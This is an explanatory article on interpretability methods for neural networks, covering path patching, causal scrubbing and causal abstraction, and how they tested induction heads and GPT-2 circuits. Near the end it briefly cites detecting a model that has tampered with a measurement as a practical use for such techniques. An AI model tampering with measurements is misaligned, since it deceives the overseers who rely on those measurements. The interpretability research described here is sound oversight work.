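A hypothesis that all paths are important scores 100 percent by definition, and one that no paths are important scores 0. A hypothesis can also score below 0 if mixing the two inputs moves the output further than the counterfactual input alone does. Because AUE is an average, it can be low even if the hypothesis fails badly on a few inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the maximum instead when rare failures matter.

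For language models, they often make the loss the final node of the graph. The correct next token always comes from the reference text, and δ is the absolute difference between the two losses. Paths that only shift probability among wrong tokens then count as unimportant, which they hope leaves fewer paths to explain.

### How a weak baseline inflates the percentage

When the graph includes the loss, a confident network inflates the proportion explained, as it inflated the loss recovered for the parenthesis model. For example, a classifier that chooses between two equally common classes and gives the right one a probability of 0.999 has a loss of 0.001. A random counterfactual input belongs to the other class half the time, which raises the loss to 6.9, so the average total effect is about 3.45.

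Now suppose a hypothesis is so poor that the patched network gives each class a probability of one half on every input. The network's loss is 0.69, so the proportion explained is 1 − 0.69/3.45, or 80 percent, even though its predictions are no better than chance. If the original classifier's confidence were 0.99999, the proportion explained would be 88 percent. With the loss from uniform guessing as the baseline, it is 0 in both cases.

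Another choice is whether to average before or after taking the absolute difference. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a dataset of questions about which of two animals is bigger. Some paths may favour an animal's name just because the word is common, which has nothing to do with size. If the dataset also asks which animal is smaller, this bias helps on half the questions and hurts on the other half. Comparing the two average losses,

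|E[L(G_H(x_r, x_c), y_r)] − E[L(G(x), y)]|,

lets the bias cancel, so those paths count as unimportant. Here L is the loss, and y and y_r are the correct answers for x and x_r. The risk is that real errors in the hypothesis cancel in the same way.

### What path patching leaves out of causal scrubbing

Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis includes no claims about features, so no other input can replace x_r on an important path. It also uses one counterfactual input throughout the network rather than several.

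This reduces the compute required, since each run combines only two inputs, but it also limits what the test can check. For the model that classifies parentheses, path patching could test whether three heads pass on all the information the output depends on, but not whether head 2.1 represents the result of the right-to-left check, because that second claim is about which strings are interchangeable.

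### Testing the textbook account of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to induction heads, which help detect the repeated name in the name-completion circuit. In ordinary text, these heads help continue repeated sequences. Given only the token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability.

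Elhage and colleagues had explained this behaviour with two heads. In their account, when B follows A, a previous-token head records at B's position that A came before. When A recurs, the induction head's query matches the key at B, and the induction head copies B to the output. Its key depends on the previous-token head, while its query and value come directly from the token embeddings.

The test model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs, and was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The researchers used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They measured the model's loss at each of the first 300 tokens in 100,000 texts that were not in its training data.

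The zero point was the hypothesis that the two induction heads don't matter. Patching every path through these heads, and no others, changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. The later hypotheses added back some of these paths, and the rest of the network ran on the reference text in every test.

The example is a line from a pop song, "I missed you so bad I missed you so", after which the model correctly predicts "bad". In the full prompt, the minimal account has 15 paths: one from "bad" to the value, one from the final "so" to the query, and 13 to the key through head 0.0, which at this stage may use any token up to and including "bad".

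Restricting only the value explained 64.1 percent, only the query 48.7 percent, and only the key 53.3 percent. Restricting all three explained 28.2 percent. The researchers then added paths in three steps. The last column below is the unexplained share multiplied by 0.702.

| Hypothesis | Main change | Proportion explained | Unexplained loss difference per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | | 28.2% | 0.50 |
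| Positional | The same tokens, also by way of the other first-layer heads | 48.6% | 0.36 |
| Long | Two more tokens of context for the query and key | 55.2% | 0.31 |
| Final | The token to be copied also affects head 1.5's key | 73.5% | 0.19 |

**The same token by other routes.** Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current position. At the final "so", such a head adds a transformed copy of "so" to the residual stream. During training, the induction heads may have adapted to the embedding and these copies together. Under the minimal hypothesis, the query still receives the embedding of "so", but the copies come from an unrelated text, so the query mixes two tokens.

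The positional hypothesis adds the eight paths from "so" through the first-layer heads to the query. To test them, the researchers computed the query on a spliced input, with the last token from the reference text and everything before it from the counterfactual text. They did the same for the value, using "bad". The score rose to 72.6 percent for the query alone and 86.2 percent for the value alone.

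For the key, they added paths from the token before "bad" through the other first-layer heads, but stopped head 0.0 from using any earlier tokens. The key's score rose only from 53.5 to 55.8 percent, which suggested that the earlier tokens had been useful.

Some first-layer heads, particularly 0.6, attend to several recent tokens, which would let an induction head match a longer phrase instead of a single token. The long hypothesis therefore lets the key at "bad" depend on the three tokens before it, "missed you so", and the query depend on the last three tokens of the text, which are the same words. A window of three tokens was the shortest that worked well.

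Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, later found that two heads in GPT-2 small differ in how much of a repeated phrase they need to match. When they edited real texts so that only one token of the phrase still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of head 5.5, part of the name-completion circuit, was still 0.43. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, by contrast, had treated both induction heads in the two-layer model as matching longer phrases.

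### A second behaviour in head 1.5

To find out what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens. They fixed one reference text, drew many counterfactual texts, and calculated the average change in loss at each token:

E[L(G_H(x_r, x_c), y_r) − L(G(x_r), y_r)].

They call this path patching attribution. It keeps the sign, so it distinguishes tokens that the patched model predicts worse from those it predicts better.

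In one text, an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the patched model did worse on repeated tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport", even where the preceding words did not match. It did better on "Jazz" in "Newport Jazz Festival", which followed an earlier mention of the Newport Folk Festival. The original model had used induction to wrongly predict "Folk" again, and patching weakened that prediction.

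The researchers proposed that head 1.5 also does something they call parroting, which means attending to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, such as names, and raising their probability whether or not the context matches. They compared two subsets of the data, one of tokens where induction tends to help and one of repeats of all but the 200 most common tokens. On the first subset, the long hypothesis left an average loss difference of 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907, so it explained about 76 percent of the effect. On the second, it left 0.777 against a baseline of 1.444, so it explained about 46 percent. The full-dataset baseline in this comparison was 0.432 instead of 0.702, perhaps because the experiment patched only head 1.5, so these percentages are not on the same scale as those in the table.

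Parroting requires the head to detect the token it might copy. The final hypothesis therefore lets head 1.5's key at "bad" depend on "bad" itself, either directly or through a first-layer head. This change produced the largest gain after the first refinement, from 55.2 to 73.5 percent.

The gain shows that these paths matter, but not what they do. Head 1.5 might instead perform ordinary induction only for certain tokens, which would require the same paths. The attention pattern is better evidence for parroting, since the head repeatedly attended to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC" in different contexts. A second role would be unsurprising, as Kissane and colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different things.

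### The same heads under causal scrubbing

Redwood Research had already tested induction heads in *Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads* (2022), on a model with the same architecture and the same numbers for the relevant heads. The study started from the minimal account and refined it in similar steps. The table gives the percentage of loss recovered when the researchers restricted the induction heads' query, key or value alone, or all three at once.

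| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Uses the last three tokens for the query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 intact for the query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as attending only to the current token, for the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

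The last step lowered the score but made the explanation more specific. Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 often attend to earlier copies of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attends to every occurrence of "Democratic" so far. Attention patterns from another text point to the wrong positions, which is why the second and third hypotheses lost information. But first-layer heads read only token embeddings, so attending to an earlier copy produces the same output as attending to the current token. The final hypothesis therefore describes these heads as attending to the current token and treats any difference from that description as unimportant.

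A further variant raised the total to 89 percent by specifying when head 0.0 departs from its usual pattern, for instance after "a" or "an". It allowed swaps of the head's attention pattern only between positions that were both typical or both atypical. Testing this variant requires causal scrubbing because it includes a claim about a feature. The earlier steps in the study made no such claims and paired each text with a single other text, so they were close to path patching.

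The 86 percent here and the 73.5 percent from path patching do not show that one explanation is better than the other. The scrubbing study's minimal claim about the key was stricter, because it let head 0.0 use only the previous token and took that head's attention pattern from another text. It still scored 79 percent, while the looser claim scored 53.3 percent under path patching. The studies measured success differently in two ways.

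First, the studies used different tokens. The scrubbing study included only predictions made after tokens for which induction tends to predict better than simple word-pair statistics. Redwood Research notes that including all tokens lowers the percentage. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues included every token, so they had more cases where the heads might be doing something other than induction.

Second, the scrubbing study compared average losses, while the path-patching study averaged absolute differences. Suppose completely patching the induction heads raises the loss on one token by 1.2 and lowers it on another by 0.2. Patching according to a hypothesis being tested raises the first loss by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.4.

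| Measure | Heads patched completely | Hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average loss | 0.50 | 0.05 | 90% |
| Average absolute change | 0.70 | 0.45 | 36% |

The patched outputs are identical in both rows. Patching lowers the loss on the word "Jazz" in the Batiste article, which would offset an error elsewhere in a comparison of averages. The sizes of the baselines also fit this explanation. In the scrubbing study, patching the heads raised the average loss from 0.160 to 0.213, a difference of 0.053, while the average absolute difference in the other study was 0.702. The two studies used different tokens, which could account for part of that gap.

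Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built small computational graphs with known mechanisms and showed that such cancellation can let a wrong hypothesis recover the full loss. They found the problem mainly in graphs that already performed imperfectly, because a wrong hypothesis can then improve some answers. Language models also perform imperfectly on ordinary text, since nobody can predict every next word.

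Regardless of how their scores compare, both studies rejected the minimal account and found that the induction heads use other first-layer heads and up to three tokens of context.

### Which heads use a number?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used path patching on GPT-2, to compare the method with other ways of replacing activations. They gave the model prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", in which the number ranged from 0 to 100. GPT-2 tends to continue with a somewhat larger, round number. The researchers wanted to know which attention heads use the first number to choose the second.

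They tested one head at a time, treating all paths through it as unimportant and everything else as important. The counterfactual was the same prompt with a different number. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random noise added to the input, and with the head's output set to zero. Path patching with a different number singled out fewer heads than adding noise did.

Heads 5.6 and 6.1 in GPT-2 small were among those that mattered more under noise. The researchers suspected that these heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, without affecting which number comes next. To check, they measured how likely the model was to continue with any number at all, and how much the output distribution changed, both overall and among numbers only.

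| Heads replaced | Replacement | KL divergence | KL divergence among numbers | Probability of a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 0 | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | Noisy input | 0.025 | 0.006 | 82.5% |
| 5.6 | Another number | 0.011 | 0.008 | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | Noisy input | 0.017 | 0.004 | 83.9% |
| 6.1 | Another number | 0.003 | 0.002 | 88.3% |
| All | Noisy input | 2.328 | 0.883 | 26.9% |
| All | Another number | 3.108 | 3.393 | 88.1% |

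Noise in either head made a numeric completion less likely, while a value from another number left that probability near 88 percent. In the last row, where every head received another number, the model was as likely as before to produce a number, but which number it produced changed greatly.

This fits the idea that the two heads help recognise numbers, but noise may also have damaged the network in ways unrelated to that role. In Zhang and Nanda's example from the name-completion task, head 0.10 normally helps by detecting the repeated name, but under noise its usual attention pattern largely disappeared and it appeared from the measurements to harm performance. A prompt with an ordinary word in place of the number would be a better test of heads 5.6 and 6.1, because it would remove the number without giving the network an abnormal input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that they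 cannot say conclusively which method is more accurate without knowing the true mechanism.

### The counterfactual defines the question

Like activation patching, path patching doesn't detect the effect of information that the two inputs share. If both prompts contain a number, the experiment measures which heads determine the size of the completion. Heads that only signal the presence of a number send the same signal for both prompts, so they appear unimportant. Similarly, in the induction study, a token's position is the same in the reference and counterfactual texts, so the researchers could leave positional information out of their hypotheses even though the heads receive it.

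Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used this property to isolate a comparison between years. Their prompts resembled "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with two digits above 32. The counterfactual prompt changed the starting year to 1701. A component that favours years above 32 on the original prompt would then favour years above 01, including many that are wrong for 1732, while a component that only signals that a year should follow would behave as before.

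They traced the circuit backward from the output and patched several paths together where necessary. To find what reached the output through MLP 10, for example, they patched both its direct path to the output and its path through MLP 11. The final circuit contained four MLPs and seven attention heads.

On the original prompts, the total probability of valid years exceeded that of invalid years by 81.7 percentage points. The difference was still 72.7 points when only the circuit received the real starting year and the rest of the model received the 01 prompt. Swapping the two inputs changed the difference to −36.6 points, which means invalid years had the higher total probability.

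Two of the seven heads, 9.1 and 8.8, also had large effects in the number-range experiment. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ranked the heads by their individual effects and added them to a hypothesis one at a time. Those two heads explained 72.8 percent of the effect, and eight of the 144 heads explained 98.0 percent. The two studies' prompts have little in common except that the model must produce a number larger than an earlier one, so the overlap is some evidence that both counterfactuals isolated that comparison.

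A single task can also need more than one counterfactual. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses two. One changes the symbol that labels the correct answer, to track how the model produces the right label. The other changes the correct content, to track how the model identifies the right answer.

The result depends on the ablation method even when researchers know exactly how a network works. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only information about position. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so the connection is not part of the circuit under that test. Setting the value to zero removes the position information and breaks the calculation,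 so the connection is essential under zero ablation. Both results are valid, so the researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task.

Scores from different counterfactuals are therefore hard to compare. The benchmark described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes which counterfactual goes with each original input, so every method is tested on the same pairs. However, the scores apply only to the differences between the inputs in those pairs.

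## Should separate paths get separate inputs? The argument over independence, 2022 to 2024

Researchers at Redwood Research developed both causal scrubbing and the general form of path patching. Path patching sends one counterfactual input along all unimportant paths, while causal scrubbing uses several. The choice affects computing time, and it can also change the result, because a claim that passes with a shared input can fail with separate ones.

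### Three rules for the unimportant paths

In the two-layer network from the earlier sections, with f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², the treeified output is

(2x₃ + x₂)² + 2x₁ + x₀.

Suppose a researcher claims that the only path that matters is the one through f₁ alone. Then x₂ keeps the reference input, 1, and the other three copies can take counterfactual inputs, which in this example are 2, 3 and 4.

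| Rule | x₃ | x₁ | x₀ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input for all unimportant paths | 3 | 3 | 3 | 58 |
| One input per receiving node | 2 | 3 | 3 | 34 |
| One input per path | 2 | 4 | 3 | 36 |

By default, causal scrubbing draws one input for each important node that also receives something unimportant. This network has two such nodes: the sum that feeds f₁, which receives x₃ through f₀, and the output, which receives x₁ and x₀ together. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues restate causal scrubbing in the version of *Causal Abstraction* published in 2025, with pseudocode that draws a new input for every unimportant connection. The pseudocode repeats this at each step back towards the input, so every unimportant path gets its own input.

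Using a shared input tests whether the behaviour survives when the rest of the network processes some other input. Using separate inputs also tests whether it survives when parts of the rest process different inputs from one another. Redwood Research considers all of these reasonable experiments that test subtly different hypotheses. A researcher who says informally that some components "don't matter" has probably not decided which hypothesis they mean.

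### Redrawing the graph

Giving every path its own input makes the result depend on how the researcher draws the network. Suppose an unimportant node computes f(x) = 2x. The researcher could redraw it as two nodes that compute 1,000 · f(x) and −999 · f(x), whose sum is still f(x). If both nodes receive the input 3, their outputs add up to 6, as before. If the first receives 3 and the second receives 2, their outputs add up to 6,000 − 3,996 = 2,004, which would probably disrupt the rest of the network's computation.

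Redrawing the graph can also make the test milder. Suppose a node that computes f(x) is split into a hundred nodes that each compute one hundredth of f(x). Giving each a separate input replaces the original node's output with an average of a hundred values of f, which is close to mean ablation even though the researcher meant to resample.

Redwood Research rejects the extreme rule partly for this reason. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue for shared inputs on the same grounds. They say that if a node is unimportant, any set of nodes that add up to it should be unimportant too, and only a shared input guarantees this. Drawing one input per receiving node is a partial solution. The hundred small nodes then share an input if they all feed the same node, but splitting that receiving node in two produces two draws instead of one.

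### Averages and cancellations

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give two further examples in favour of sharing inputs. In one, three components compute the same function f, and a later node V takes their mean. Networks may develop such copies, especially when trained with dropout, because the copies make performance decline gradually as components drop out.

Suppose f is always +1 or −1, with equal probability. When the three components share an input, V outputs +1 or −1. With three separate inputs, the components all agree only a quarter of the time. Otherwise V outputs ⅓ or −⅓, values it never produces in ordinary use, and later parts of the network may respond strangely. A poor score could then reflect this disturbance even if nothing about the current input passes through V.

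The other example is a component that cancels the skip connection, the route that carries x around it unchanged. On the dataset, f₀(x) is approximately −x, so f₀(x) + x is close to zero whatever the input. A network might learn this to erase information that is irrelevant or harmful to its predictions. Take a reference input of 5:

| What carries a counterfactual input | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
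| Nothing | −5 + 5 | 0 |
| Only the path through f₀ | −2 + 5 | 3 |
| Only the skip connection | −5 + 2 | −3 |
| Both, with a shared input of 2 | −2 + 2 | 0 |
| Both, with inputs of 2 and 7 | −2 + 7 | 5 |

Each path has an effect on its own, but the two together have none if they carry the same input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that the pair is unimportant, and using the same input for both paths lets a researcher leave the pair out of the explanation.

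The pair can be left out of the shortest account of the output on this dataset, but not out of an account meant to predict what the network does on unfamiliar inputs, where f₀ may stop cancelling x. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict the claim to the dataset.

### What separate inputs add

The main argument for separating inputs is that it makes a hypothesis more specific. Each additional independent draw allows combinations that a shared input rules out, so the hypothesis makes more predictions that could be wrong. In the cancellation example, separate inputs reveal that the two paths have to agree, and an explanation would have to include this to pass the test.

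Separate draws can also make two hypotheses easier to compare. In the parenthesis study, the researchers tested whether the output of the second attention layer helps convey to head 2.1 whether the right-to-left check fails at a given position. The hypothesis that it does requires a separate draw at each position, from strings that agree on the check there, while the hypothesis that it doesn't allows any string. Using one random string for all positions under the second hypothesis would change both whether the strings must agree on the check and whether positions share a string. The researchers tried this and found that sharing the string worsened the loss by itself.

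Redwood Research does not go as far as sampling every unimportant node separately. Its researchers expect a network to need "somewhat reasonable" inputs that keep some of their usual correlations, though they aren't sure which ones. If the default broke all these correlations, nearly every hypothesis would need a list of exceptions to get a decent score.

### When ignoring a correlation improves the score

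Separate inputs can make a test easier to pass as well as harder, so more swaps do not always make a test stricter.

Redwood Research gives an example with a single neuron that represents two quantities, u and v. These are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to compute a·u² + b·v², and the model computes

(c·u + d·v)² + e = c²u² + d²v² + 2cd·uv + e.

The term 2cd·uv is interference, an error that arises because both quantities share one neuron. Its variance is 4c²d², and it adds that amount to the model's average squared error. If a researcher calls the term unimportant and replaces it with its value on a random input, the error no longer occurs on the examples that caused it, but its average size is the same, so the average loss doesn't change.

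The interference can be written as cd·uv + cd·uv, with a separate input drawn for each half. Each half has variance c²d², and the variances of independent terms add, so the total is 2c²d². The scrubbed model then appears to have half as much interference as the real one, or a tenth as much if the term is split into ten equal pieces. This improvement could hide a real mistake elsewhere in the explanation. The default rule of one input per receiving node prevents this when both halves feed the same node, but correlated errors that enter at different places can still shrink.

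Something similar happened with the parenthesis model, where head 2.1 reads the sum of several earlier components' outputs at each position. When each position's sum came from a single string, the hypothesis recovered 77 percent of the loss. When the researchers took the embedding and the second attention layer's output from an unrelated string, the score rose to 81 percent. When they also drew the remaining three terms from three different strings that agreed on the check, it rose to 84 percent. The score should have fallen or stayed the same, because the claim had become more specific.

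The likely reason is that some strings pass the check at a position but still carry a misleading signal that they are unbalanced. Combining terms from different strings weakened that signal. The researchers concluded that the gains were not legitimate, because a hypothesis that allows the terms to come from different strings also allows them to come from one string, and the score was 77 percent when they did.

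Circuits that suppress a rule of thumb pose a related problem. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of names the model has already seen, which hurts performance on prompts where copying a name is right. An explanation that leaves these heads out can therefore overstate how well the copying heads perform, and Redwood Research warns that this could make an incomplete explanation look complete.

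### A guessing game

A hypothesis can also supply information the network doesn't have. In another of Redwood Research's examples, a model receives a number and a game mode, which is equally likely to be easy or hard. It has to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know".

| Mode | Score if right | Score if wrong | Score for "I don't know" |
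|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

Guessing earns an average of 0.5 points in easy mode and −5 in hard mode. The model therefore guesses in easy mode and outputs "I don't know" in hard mode, averaging 0.25 points overall.

Suppose someone proposes that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. The second half is false, because in hard mode the model says "I don't know". To test the hypothesis, causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same output according to the hypothesis. For a hard input whose correct answer is 1, half the replacements are other hard inputs, and the model still says "I don't know". The other half are easy inputs on which the model guesses 1, which is the right answer to the original question. The average score in hard mode therefore rises from 0 to 5 points.

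In easy mode, half of the guesses become "I don't know", so the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But the overall average is (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, over ten times the model's real score. The information about the hash came from the procedure that selected the replacement inputs. Treeification didn't cause this, since the graph in this example has only an input and an output. Path patching with randomly drawn counterfactuals avoids the problem because it never uses a hypothesis to select inputs.

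### Wrong hypotheses that recover the full loss

The first small graph that Scheurer and colleagues tested adds four digits from left to right, and they tried 24 hypotheses about the order of addition. Swapping the first two digits makes no real difference, and the test accepted both versions. The other orders scored worse, especially those that got more of the intermediate sums wrong. The scores therefore ranked the hypotheses sensibly on a network that solves its task perfectly.

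The problems appeared when the network made mistakes. In Scheurer and colleagues' simplest case, the input is two bits and the right answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The model returns the first bit, which is right half the time. The false hypothesis says that it returns the second bit. Causal scrubbing therefore preserves the second bit and randomises the first, so the output becomes random and is still right half the time. The average error is 0.5 before and after, which they count as full recovery. But the example is somewhat degenerate, because random labels also give an error of 0.5, so the usual percentage would divide zero by zero.

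A second example avoids this. The input is a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and the model returns their sum plus a mistaken 2. Its error is always 2, compared with an average of 6 for random labels. The false hypothesis says that the last number doesn't matter, and resampling it has the following effects:

| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
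| 1 or −1 | The same | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss. If the loss were squared error, the average would rise from 4 to 6, and the mistake would be visible.

### Two proposed repairs

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual examples instead of relying on the average. Path patching usually takes the absolute change in loss on each example before averaging. By this measure, the two-bit hypothesis leaves an unexplained difference of 0.5 and the sum hypothesis leaves a difference of 1, so neither passes.

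In the discussion below Redwood Research's appendix, a reader similarly suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original model's. Suppose a model computes sin(x), and the researcher measures its squared error on data where the right answer is always 0. A scrubbed model that computes cos(x) would have the same average error, so the explanation would get a perfect score even though the two models' outputs are quite different.

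The reply was that a researcher who wants to explain why the model computes a sine can choose a measure that rewards exactly that. Matching outputs also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. If a model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a circuit with one sine component matches it on every input but misses the two others, which cancel. Per-example measures catch more false hypotheses, but they also require an explanation to account for noise, such as the interference in the single neuron, so they penalise some explanations that describe the main mechanism correctly.

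Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis, an approach developed largely from ideas at the Alignment Research Center. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original hypothesis and the addition permit it. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original left out something that matters.

In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the mode matters. Hard inputs could then replace only other hard inputs, the model would again output "I don't know", and the average would fall from 2.625 to 0.25. For the parenthesis model, the adversary could require all the terms at a position to come from one string, which would bring the score back to 77 percent.

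This repair does not detect the false hypothesis about the sum. Whatever the adversary adds, the replacements for the last number have the same average as the originals, so the increases and decreases in error cancel out. A stronger adversary could choose the most damaging swap that the hypothesis allows. Always inserting 1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3. But one participant in the discussion of these examples suggested that a worst-case score is probably less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

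Another practical obstacle is that an adversary may want to redraw the network in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, and Redwood Research knew of no general way to combine the redrawn network with that hypothesis. Its researchers suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, so they don't expect causal scrubbing to work like a proof checker.

### How mixed inputs produce abnormal activations

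Resampling is supposed to keep activations realistic by taking every value from a real input. On a tree, this holds for the inserted values but not for the values the network computes from them. In 2023, *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, by Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, described the process in two steps.

Suppose that nodes A and B are always equal on the dataset, either both 1 or both −1, and that a later node C adds them. The test takes A from an input where it is 1 and B from another where it is −1. Each value is normal, but the combination never occurs in an ordinary run. C then outputs 0, which is itself abnormal because C outputs only 2 or −2 on real inputs, and later nodes receive this abnormal value.

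If A and B are both unimportant, giving them the same counterfactual input keeps them consistent. If only one is unimportant, C still receives one value computed from the reference input and another from the counterfactual input. Causal scrubbing preserves the relationships in the hypothesis and randomises the rest, so how abnormal the network's state becomes depends partly on how much the researcher has specified.

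One alternative, which Jenner and colleagues call locally consistent abstraction, is to check each step separately. A researcher learns a translation from the network's activations to the values in the explanation, then checks whether each node's value follows from its immediate inputs. A mixed state can reach C, but the test stops after comparing C's output with the prediction.

The local and global approaches can disagree sharply. For example, a network might simulate a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, while an explanation describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is nearly right, so the local error is small. But a double pendulum is chaotic, so after enough steps the two simulations have nothing in common, and a test based only on the final output would score the explanation as completely wrong. The local method, however, accepts some explanations that treat a node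 as fixed because it happens to have the same value on every input in the dataset. A global test may expose the mechanism behind that value by giving the node an unusual combination of inputs.

### Does the tree make a test stricter?

Jenner and colleagues say treeification is the only way in which causal scrubbing is stricter than the other methods they compare. Because the tree can mix more inputs, it can reach states that interventions on the original graph cannot, and a hypothesis may fail in those states.

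A small network shows how this can happen. The input x feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and B and C both feed the output D. B copies x, C computes x − B, and D outputs whether B + C is positive. In an ordinary run C is 0, so D correctly outputs whether x is positive. The hypothesis is that only the sign matters at every point.

On the original graph, this hypothesis survives any replacement with values from inputs of the same sign. If x is 5, the sum stays positive under any such replacement. If the researcher changes B to 2, C becomes 3 and the sum is still 5. If the researcher also sets C to 0, its normal value on another input, the sum is 2.

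The tree has two copies of B. If the copy that feeds D carries 1, the copy that feeds C carries 7, and C receives 1 directly from the input, then the sum is 1 + (1 − 7) = −5 and D gives the wrong answer. All the inputs are positive, so the hypothesis fails.

In the comments below the comparison, someone who had worked with causal scrubbing preferred to call treeification "more expressive" than to call it stricter. The tree lets a researcher state claims that the original graph cannot express, such as that a first-layer head matters to one particular second-layer head and to nothing else. The commenter added that causal scrubbing encourages researchers to redraw the network freely.

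Both descriptions are right. The tree adds ways for a fixed hypothesis, such as the one about signs, to fail. It also gives a researcher who hasn't settled on a hypothesis more claims to choose from, including that the two copies of B must agree.

Jenner accepted that treeification makes hypotheses more expressive but was less sure about letting researchers redraw the graph as any equivalent one, because a hypothesis might then no longer make a precise claim about the original computation. The commenter replied that the graph is mainly a tool for describing causes and breaking a problem into parts, and has no special value in itself, but agreed that some applications might need to restrict how researchers redraw it.

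A stricter test is not always better, because it makes acceptable explanations longer and harder to find. One proposed use of explanations is to detect when a model produces a familiar behaviour for an unfamiliar reason. The explanation should then fail on the unusual input, but it would not if the test were so strict that the explanation had to include the unusual mechanism.

### Causal abstraction, which leaves the graph whole

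The main alternative, set out in *Causal Abstraction*, intervenes on the network as it stands. A researcher makes the same change to the network and the proposed explanation, then checks whether they still agree. The basic operation is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching.

In the earlier hypothesis, A and B represent whether the first and second numbers are greater than 3, and D represents whether at least one of them is. On an input where A and B are both false, the researcher replaces A with its value from an input where the first number is 6. The explanation, with A′ changed to "true", predicts that D switches to "true". If the network's answer also switches, the hypothesis passes this trial. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the explanation's prediction matches the network's answer.

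Causal scrubbing never makes this kind of prediction. It performs only swaps that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and *Causal Abstraction* points out that the method uses the explanation only to choose inputs and does not intervene on the explanation itself. An explanation in which every node stores everything it receives therefore passes, because it permits no meaningful swaps. Jenner and colleagues note that the other methods they compare reject it.

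Keeping the graph whole also avoids the exponential computation a treeified test requires, since an interchange intervention takes roughly one pass through each graph. However, many interventions are possible, and it is unclear how many a researcher has to try.

Early versions of causal abstraction changed only one node of the explanation at a time, which was too weak a test. Jenner and colleagues constructed a network in which five nodes compute the same thing and the output is their majority vote. Replacing any one node leaves a majority intact, so an explanation that assigns the nodes the wrong roles can pass every test that changes only one node. Changing several nodes at once reveals the error, and later versions allow this.

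*Causal Abstraction* also describes path patching within the framework, using recursive interchange interventions, in which the value inserted in one run comes from another run that was itself modified. This covers the four-pass procedure that Wang and colleagues used for the name-completion circuit. That procedure gives one node two values by using two runs, whereas treeification would use two copies of the node.

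### What the low scores mean

Some months after the first results, a member of the causal scrubbing team wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers. Scores around 95 percent would have inclined them to think an explanation was basically correct. The actual scores were lower, and they could not tell whether the explanations were nearly good enough or too incomplete to be useful.

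Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, was more definite in a later review of Redwood Research's original post. He wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon that line of work a few months later. In his view, explanations score badly because they really are unimpressive, and nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. He suggested that few others adopted the method because it is fairly annoying to implement and brings researchers little reward. He also thought that researchers who work with model internals should judge their techniques by performance on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement.

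Shlegeris defended the design itself. Scoring a whole explanation with a single number requires making every permitted swap at once, and he didn't see a simpler way to get that number.

The examples in this debate support part of his conclusion. A low score shows that something in the hypothesis is wrong, possibly its implicit claim that everything it leaves out is independent, but it doesn't show how serious the mistake is. The refinements that raised the induction hypothesis's score mostly added routes to the original account, which suggests that the account was incomplete rather than baseless.

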